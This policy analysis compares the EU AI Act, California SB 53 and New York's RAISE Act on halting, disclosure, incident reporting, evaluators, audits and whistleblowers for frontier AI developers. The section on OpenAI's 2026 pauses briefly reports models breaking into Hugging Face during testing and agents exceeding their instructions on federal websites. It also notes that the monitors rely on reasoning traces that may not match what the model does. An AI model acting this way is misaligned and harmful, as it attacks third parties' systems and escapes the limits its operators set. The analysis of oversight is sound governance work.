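If the AI Office doubts the company's judgement, the AI Act provides several ways to test it. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code.

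*Article 93* allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request mitigations, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on recall does not mention an evaluation, so the Commission could perhaps act on other evidence, such as a serious incident. Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

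Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, so Meta cannot avoid a recall by staying out of the Code.

The European Commission's powers to enforce AI Act obligations took effect on 2 August 2026, and it intends to use them sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves recalls and fines for cases where discussion is not enough.

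The Commission has less power over a model's development than over its release. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability on the market, so they would do little about a model that a company was still training or using only internally. The Commission might be able to request a pause in training as a mitigation, but Article 93 does not mention one. The Code carries over the full Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, but the Commission's clearest power to enforce it covers only release.

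### What remains in California

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not forbid the release of any model because of its risks. Its closest provision is the fourth of the ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. The developer must describe how it approaches reviewing its assessments, and the adequacy of its mitigations, "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

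A company can promise to consider a risk assessment without promising to act on it. Suppose a company finds that its new model could help a novice make a chemical weapon and that the model's safeguards are easy to defeat. If its framework promises only that executives will consider the findings, they can read and discuss them, release the model anyway, and still keep that promise. The company would have to publish a summary of the assessment, which might deter it, but SB 53 would not stop the release.

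The topic also leaves out development. A company must describe how it manages risks from internal use, but it does not have to explain when, if ever, it would stop training a model.

California's legislators seem to have known that they were leaving a gap. They wrote in their findings that they wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law does not make due care a general duty, and it does not provide for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against a dangerous release. It does provide for injunctions when a safety employee sues over retaliation for reporting a danger.

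### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature originally went much further. Under *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model when deployment posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

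This ban was stronger than the Seoul promise in one respect, because it did not depend on thresholds that the company had set, so a developer could have followed its own policy and still broken the law. It was weaker in another, because it did not cover training. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate frontier models or to comply with the law. A company that used a dangerous unreleased model to run its customer service could therefore have breached the ban.

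The Attorney General could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, as well as an injunction. For a ban on dangerous releases, the injunction was probably the more important remedy, because a court could have used it to stop the release or order the company to shut off access. A fine comes after the release, when the harm may already have happened and the weights may be public.

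The New York State Senate's amended text repeals the whole 2025 article. Its replacement has no ban on risky deployment and no mention of injunctions. The maximum penalties fall to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The definition of "deploy" no longer includes the company's own use. In place of the ban, New York has only the same provision as California, on reviewing assessments before deployment.

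New York has no rule against developing a model that is too dangerous, but the amended law still forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the new office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file it.

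### Is "unreasonable risk" a workable test?

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, contained a similar ban. Its rules on training and shutdown also came closer to the development half of the Seoul promise, but the bill had no risk-based ban on training models.

The governors of both states objected to the bills as a whole, and some of their objections apply to the bans. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. That is a fair criticism of rules for ordinary software, where the same program might be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. It is less convincing for the harms these bans targeted, because a model that can guide somebody through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever the company intends people to use it.

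Governor Hochul's complaint, that the New York bill was not specific enough, is harder to answer. American courts often decide whether somebody took an unreasonable risk, and one well-known method comes from the judge Learned Hand, who proposed it in 1947. A person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the reduction in the probability of that harm:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability × size of harm

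Suppose a filter costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so releasing the model without the filter looks unreasonable. But if the filter reduces the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected saving is only $500,000, and leaving it out looks reasonable. Courts can draw on long experience when they apply this reasoning to cars or ladders, but nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is 1% or 0.1%.

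A developer would therefore have struggled to know in advance whether a release was legal. After a disaster, a court might also have thought the risk more obvious than it had been. A cautious company might have held back useful models, while a reckless one might have counted on nobody being able to prove its risk estimate wrong.

Another worry is that developers would have to answer for crimes that other people commit with their models. The drafters of the 2025 text had partly dealt with this. If a person had used the model to do harm, the developer would have been responsible only if three conditions held:

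- its activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

The main argument for a ban is that it sets a minimum standard for every large developer. Disclosure works best on companies that care about their reputation, and the company most likely to release a dangerous model may care the least. A ban also gives employees and directors who want to delay a launch a legal reason to do so, which is useful when the company is under pressure from competitors.

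The vagueness of the test seems a better reason to rewrite the ban than to drop it. The legislature could have let the new office define "unreasonable risk" through rules and worked examples. Vagueness also does not explain the loss of the injunction, which would have been useful even without the ban. If a company's framework clearly promised to hold back a certain kind of model, a court could have ordered the company to keep that promise without deciding what "unreasonable" means.

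### Does the duty to follow a framework preserve the promise?

Defenders of the state laws can argue that the laws keep the Seoul promise indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework says that the company will halt when its safeguards fall short, carrying on is illegal, and the Seoul promise would carry a penalty for the first time.

This is right for a well-written promise. Suppose a framework reads: "We will not release a model that reaches tier 3 until an outside team has spent 20 days trying to defeat its safeguards and failed." If the company releases such a model after ten days of testing, the Attorney General has a simple case. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a violation of the law, so someone inside the company could safely provide the evidence.

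A company may leave the promise not to develop or deploy out of its framework. None of the ten topics a framework must cover is about halting, and a framework could cover them all by explaining who reviews the assessments and when. Measure 4.2 of the Code, however, binds a signatory whether or not its framework repeats the rule.

A company may also keep the promise but word it loosely. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported that it could continue to develop a model only if the model's risk score after mitigation was "high" or lower. An outsider with access to the score could check that rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold during development. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its internal safety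 group's advice on which safeguards are enough. A prosecutor would have to show that the risks were not sufficiently minimised, which would be much harder than checking a score. The revision came before SB 53 became a transparency bill, so the duty to comply cannot have caused it.

It also matters which document contains the promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the law in California and the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a company promises to halt only in a document like the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that the promise is not part of its legal framework and that breaking it is not a violation. The Attorney General might reply that the promise was a misleading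 statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but that would be difficult to prove if the company meant to keep the promise when it made it.

Even the legal document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. A company that skipped an assessment during training would not clearly have violated that wording.

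Finally, a company can amend its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company would only have to publish its reasons.

Suppose a company does none of this and simply breaks a clear promise. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day:

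$500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.4 million

Unless a court finds several violations in one release, the penalty is less than a day's revenue, and bad publicity would probably hurt the company more. In the EU, the maximum penalty is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, and the Commission can also request that the company take the model off the market.

The indirect argument therefore holds only for companies that still choose to make a clear promise to halt. Such a promise is more credible now that breaking it is illegal, but this has no effect on companies that never make one.

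### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models. The pauses show that a leading company can halt development, and they are a useful test of whether the law contributed to such a decision.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume.

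On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had slowed the model's release because of these capabilities.

OpenAI responded to both developments by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, although smaller runs continued so that it could study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they could move to more secure systems. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

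OpenAI also adopted a more specific rule for halting than anything in the Code or the state laws. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's own wording is slightly softer, with teams "expected to" pause. The rule also depends on the monitors detecting the problem, and they rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes does not always reflect what the model is doing.

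A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

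### Did any law require the pauses?

No federal rule seems to have done so. The federal review process for advanced models was voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). President Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. New York's amended law was not yet in force.

California's law was in force and may have required something close to a pause. If the Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models was part of OpenAI's legal framework, the law required the company to have sufficient safeguards in place while developing such a model, and pausing until they were ready was an obvious way to comply. But OpenAI had found only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the rule doesn't require a halt. The company also said its new approach "extends beyond" the existing framework.

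OpenAI had signed the EU's Code, so Measure 4.2 allowed it to continue development only if it judged the risks acceptable. The Commission's enforcement powers began that summer, and the AI Office was already holding technical discussions with providers. The Office could have raised the July incident there, but there is no sign that it asked for a pause.

OpenAI's August announcement mentions the incident, the evidence about Astra and the company's own framework, but no law or regulator. The omission is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that legal duties were not the main reason for the pause. A company that expects to be sued has a motive to avoid calling a pause legally necessary, because people would then ask why it had not stopped sooner.

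The company's own structure is another possible source of pressure. Since its restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit has overseen safety decisions through a committee that can halt releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee's members have a duty to the company's mission rather than its profits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. But his testimony was about delays to models in general and does not connect the committee to either training pause.

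OpenAI most likely stopped because its managers were alarmed by what its models had done, and perhaps also by what lawmakers and the public would think. Both pauses followed incidents, whereas under the Seoul commitments, a company was meant to test its models against a threshold and stop before anything went wrong. The evidence about Astra did involve a threshold, but it came after the attack on Hugging Face.

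If OpenAI had continued training, the authorities could have done little to stop it under the AI laws. California's Attorney General could have sought a penalty by proving that the company had broken its own framework, but SB 53 provides no injunction to halt training. The Commission could not have recalled Astra, because OpenAI had not yet released it. It could have evaluated the model and requested mitigations, but OpenAI could have disputed whether those included a pause.

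## What must companies disclose, and to whom?

Neither the Code nor SB 53 expressly required OpenAI to announce its training pauses in 2026, though both require a good deal of other disclosure. California and New York require companies to publish most of what they disclose, while the Code requires them to send most of it to the AI Office in confidence.

In paragraphs VII and VIII of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, the companies promised some openness to the public and more detail to trusted actors such as their home governments. They set a deadline for publishing a framework but did not otherwise specify what they would disclose or when.

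### What does the public see?

SB 53 turns the promise of public transparency into two documents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish its framework on its website. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of:

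- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- anything else it did to follow its framework for this model

A company can include all this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. New York's list is the same in the text published by the State Senate.

In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to report what their models can and cannot do. The state laws don't directly require this, though a summary of the risk assessments should reveal any dangerous capabilities.

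The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Measure 10.2). A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full documents. Researchers could reply that they can't find mistakes in an assessment they have never seen. The Code doesn't settle this disagreement, and it sets no deadline for publishing. This hardly matters for a large frontier developer in California, which has to publish anyway, but it matters more for a European developer with revenue below $500 million.

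None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell the public why it considered a model safe enough to release. An earlier version of SB 53 came close, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it made the decision, and the limits of the assessments it relied on. The final law omits this requirement. A reader of a transparency report today might learn that a model can help novices with dangerous biology and that the company tested its safeguards, but not why the company accepted the remaining risk.

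### What does the AI Office see?

The AI Office does receive those reasons. Signatories of the Code send it their unredacted frameworks and, normally by the day of release, a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. Besides justifying the company's decision, the report must contain the evidence, including:

- how the company developed the model and has used it, for example to build or monitor other models
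- the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- estimates of each systemic risk, comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- all relevant test results, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
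- the safety measures and their limitations, and the security measures and how they meet the company's security goal
- how the company expects to develop its models over the next six months

The random samples let the Office check the company's interpretation of its results. Suppose a company reports that its model failed most of the tasks in a test on cyberattacks. The samples might show that the model failed because the testing software crashed, and not because it lacked the ability. But five samples may be too few. If crashes spoiled 10% of the attempts, the chance that five random samples would include none of them is:

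0.9^5 ≈ 59%

With 30 samples the chance falls to about 4%. The Office can ask for more samples, so it could probably solve this problem if it had enough staff to read them.

The report must also cover developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient way to train models, or a new model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow than that of earlier models. Reporting these developments could give the Office early notice of problems that other developers will soon face.

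The company must update the report if its case for accepting the risks weakens, and must send the Office each update within five business days. It can redact the report only where national security law requires this.

California and New York require nothing comparable. Large developers do not even have to send their frameworks to the state, since officials can read them online. New York's new office may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks and to provide more information after incidents.

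New York's 2025 text would have given officials better access. According to AGORA's copy of the text, they could have asked to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The amended text contains neither duty.

The Seoul promise to share details with home governments has also changed. Under the Code, an American company sends its detailed reports to the EU rather than the US government. California is allowed, but not required, to pass incident reports on to the federal government.

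### Reports on internal use

The states regularly receive one kind of report, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of frontier models. The developer must send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can choose an alternative schedule and tell the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

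The word "any" limits this duty to assessments the company has made, so a company that made none in a quarter would presumably have nothing to send. But it could not avoid the subject for long, because its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use.

The California committee wanted companies to publish these assessments because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The confidential summaries that replaced them are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. The SB 53 provision that lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government does not mention the summaries. New York's law lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies.

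If a company never releases a model, these summaries may be the only regular account of the model's risks that any authority receives. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed requiring developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own protocol. The final law has no such requirement, so the state might not learn that a model has reached a threshold until the next summary, up to three months later.

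### How quickly must companies report incidents?

The Seoul companies did not promise to report incidents. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. New York's period also starts earlier, as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that spent ten days confirming its suspicions could argue that California's 15 days began only once it had confirmed them, but it would already have missed New York's deadline.

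Both states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Code has no 24-hour rule, and its deadlines depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
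- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The duty applies even if the company only suspects this, as long as it is reasonably likely. The table applies the three sets of deadlines to four invented cases.

| Incident | The Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
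| A model acting without human oversight wrecks a power grid, and 60 people die | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Hackers steal a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | 10 days | No report | No report |

The most worrying gap in the state laws is in the reporting of stolen weights. Thieves could strip out the model's safeguards and misuse it months later, but the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or injury. Earlier drafts were stricter. California's July 2025 version would have covered any unauthorised access to the weights, and New York's 2025 text would have covered a theft that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In its September analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly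 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists California's change among the amendments legislators made to meet objections.

The Code also requires more information than the states do. After the initial report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. They allow a developer to amend its report later but don't require it.

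The public can also report critical safety incidents to either state, which could help if a company doesn't notice one or keeps quiet about it. But the reports themselves are exempt from public records laws, so the public will learn little from them. California will publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents each year from January 2027, and New York will do so from January 2028.

### What may companies leave out?

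The Seoul exception for sensitive commercial information required a company to weigh the information's sensitivity against how much the public would gain from seeing it, so commercial sensitivity alone did not justify withholding it.

The Code keeps the Seoul commitments' exception for "sensitive commercial information" in published summaries, but doesn't require companies to weigh secrecy against the societal benefit of disclosure. The state laws don't require this either, and allow redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

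The state exception is narrower than Seoul's in one respect, because it protects trade secrets rather than commercially sensitive information in general. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A new training method would usually qualify, but an embarrassing test result probably would not, even though it might drive customers away.

The states also add a check that Seoul lacked. A developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. A reader could then judge, for example, whether a company had a plausible public safety reason for removing a test method. But neither law gives officials a routine right to see the original. Under the Code, the AI Office already has the full text, but the public gets no explanation of what is missing.

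### When must outsiders test a model?

The state laws require companies to disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators, but don't require them to use any. A company could comply by reporting that it used none, much as it could under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text. California's July 2025 version called for more detail: how long third parties had access before release, how extensive that access was, whether they were independent, and whether the company had restricted their work or what they could say about it. Without these details, a reader can't easily tell how thorough the testing was.

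The Code requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. A company can go without them only if its model qualifies as similarly safe, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified one.

Evaluators must be experts in the risk and have experience testing models. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The Code does not specify how much paid work would make an evaluator financially dependent, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify.

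A company could abuse the exception for failed searches by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code limits this by requiring companies to give outside testers adequate access, information and time. A company that goes without outside testers must explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions for doing so.

After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

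Companies must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety. A company that objects can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. These protections go well beyond the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part.

### The audits that legislators dropped

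An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. Neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit, but early versions of both did.

The annual audits that the California committee added to SB 53 in July 2025 would have given independent auditors all the information they needed to check whether a developer had followed its safety protocol. The auditors would also have judged whether the protocol was clear enough to draw meaningful conclusions from, which would have discouraged the vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found. The Attorney General would have received a summary within 30 days and included it in an annual public report.

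The committee compared companies without auditors to students marking their own exams. It delayed the audits until 2030 because critics had objected that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. It expected the audit requirement to create demand for auditors and so help the market grow. Legislators removed the requirement in September, before any audits had taken place.

New York's RAISE Act included audits and whistleblower protections when it was introduced, but the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had neither. Accounts often get this wrong, and some law-firm summaries describe the original act as containing both.

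The first Senate print, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, would have required an independent audit every year. The auditor would have reported any breaches and assessed the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have had to publish the report with appropriate redactions. The print also protected employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It counted contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as employees. The first Assembly print, on the New York State Senate's website, also refers to audit reports and has a section on employees' rights.

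Print 6453-B, the version of the RAISE Act that passed, has no provisions for audits or whistleblower protections. It goes straight from the transparency requirements to the penalties. The amended text of 2026 therefore did not remove those provisions, which were already gone.

The California committee seems to have missed this. In its July analysis, it reported that the RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses, required audits and protected whistleblowers, but its footnote linked to an earlier print of the bill. It then cited the act's passage as a sign of how important audits might be. So California added audits partly because of a New York requirement that no longer existed.

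California has since tried to build the market for auditors by other means. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

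The SB 813 scheme is voluntary, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to ask for one. But if the scheme produces enough good auditors, it will weaken the main practical objection to making audits compulsory.

### Who protects whistleblowers?

Without an auditor, employees are often best placed to notice a broken promise. SB 53's protection for safety staff covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. A developer may not use a contract to silence them.

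The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and need only show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in, say, a dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

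Most of a developer's staff are outside this group. Suppose an engineer who trains models but has no safety role believes a new model is dangerous. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 does not protect the engineer for reporting the danger. If the company has broken its own framework, the engineer is in a better position, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law.

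The September amendments removed protections for contractors. The July version would have stopped developers from silencing outside firms that helped assess catastrophic risks, or those firms' employees. The final law encourages companies to use outside evaluators, yet it gives a contractor who finds a serious danger while testing a model less protection than a member of the company's own safety team doing the same work.

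The Code covers more people but binds companies less firmly. One of its several examples of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if the person reasonably believes it to be true. Signatories don't have to follow that particular example. The EU's whistleblower directive applies separately. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought existing legal protections left gaps, and in July 2025 they urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

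## Does a duty to follow their own framework lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may encourage companies to write safety frameworks that are easy to comply with. Both laws penalise a large developer for breaking its framework but let the developer decide most of what it contains, so a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. A cautious company might therefore replace "will" with "may" and promise only what it was sure to do anyway.

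Companies are largely free to choose what their frameworks say. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles for governing frontier AI, found no more than partial alignment with any of them, and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Whether companies respond by making vaguer promises depends on the consequences they would face for breaking them.

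### What would a broken promise cost?

Suppose a company's framework promises 20 days of outside testing before each major release. The company sees a 20% chance that it will break this promise, perhaps because a rival launches first, and a 50% chance that California's Attorney General would then pursue the case and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost of making the promise is:

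0.20 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If the new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, waiting 20 days would cost $20 million, 200 times as much. These figures are invented, apart from the maximum penalty, but the gap is so wide that more careful estimates would probably not close it.

A fine this small gives the company little reason to weaken its wording, because a firm promise pays for itself if it earns more than $100,000 in goodwill. But the company also has little reason to keep the promise, because once the rival has launched, skipping the tests saves $20 million and adds only $500,000 in expected fines. With a 50% chance of a penalty, keeping the promise would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $40 million.

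The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, which is enough to affect both decisions. But the AI Office would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act as well as its own framework.

Lawsuits and reputation probably matter more than California's fines. In a court case, the company might have to hand over internal documents, and a finding that it had broken a safety promise could help anyone who later sued it over an accident. If these costs came to $20 million, the expected cost of making the promise would rise from $100,000 to $2.1 million. Lawyers may also give more weight to the worst case than to the average, and OpenAI put its legal department in charge of updating its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the Code.

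Companies also risk their reputation when they break a voluntary promise, so the law accounts for only part of this risk. The law adds an authority that can sue and some protection for safety staff who report a violation, and both make a breach harder to hide.

### What might keep promises firm?

California's ban on misleading statements should deter a company from publishing a reassuring framework and ignoring it. But it could also encourage vagueness, because "we test every model for 20 days" is much easier to prove false than "we test our models thoroughly". The law's good-faith exception limits this problem.

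The duty to publish a justification for material changes protects promises that are already in a framework. When Anthropic announced its plan to comply with SB 53, it argued that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. That seems right for promises in the legal framework, but a company that expects to have to explain weakening a promise may prefer not to make it, or to make it in another document.

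Public comparison between companies can reward firm wording. Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to phrases such as "we may consider" than to "we will". They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A company will find it hard to claim that a promise is impractical when a competitor has already made it. Still, the comparison only matters if customers, investors or potential employees care about the result.

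The Code's requirement of a "state-of-the-art" framework goes further, because it sets a minimum that should rise as the industry improves. But that minimum depends partly on what other developers do, so it might fall if all the leading companies loosened their promises. Some frameworks already use competitors as a baseline. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, so a Meta model may not reach it if a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

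### Frameworks that weakened before SB 53

Companies were loosening their frameworks before any state could fine them for breaking one. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been medium risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same revision as an improvement, with "stronger requirements" for minimising risk.

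Stelling and colleagues also tracked xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. The table shows some of the changes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside red teams unredacted publications |
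| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It will update safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models | It may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Its threshold for AI research gives the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress | The threshold refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
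| Google DeepMind | It has no provision on competitors' risks | It can use a comparison with competitors' risks to justify deployment |

xAI made another change that looks worse. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company.

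SB 53 is a poor explanation for most of this. OpenAI's revision came too early to be a response to the bill, and xAI published its new version while legislators were still rewriting it. Google DeepMind released version 3.0 before the law took effect, although the company could have anticipated it. The Code was already out when xAI made its changes, but a company preparing to comply with it would have had reason to make its thresholds more measurable, not less. Competition and faster progress in AI are likelier causes.

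### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has a second document to meet its legal duties. It published this document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 and was the first major AI company to present such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a "voluntary safety policy" that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

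With this split, a company may promise more overall while promising less in the document the Attorney General can enforce. Anthropic has two documents, and Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive.

The rules do, however, seem to have led companies to make promises about a wider range of risks. OpenAI removed manipulation from its main concerns in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework includes it, as the Code requires. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the next version of the company's voluntary policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks and its references to cyber operations.

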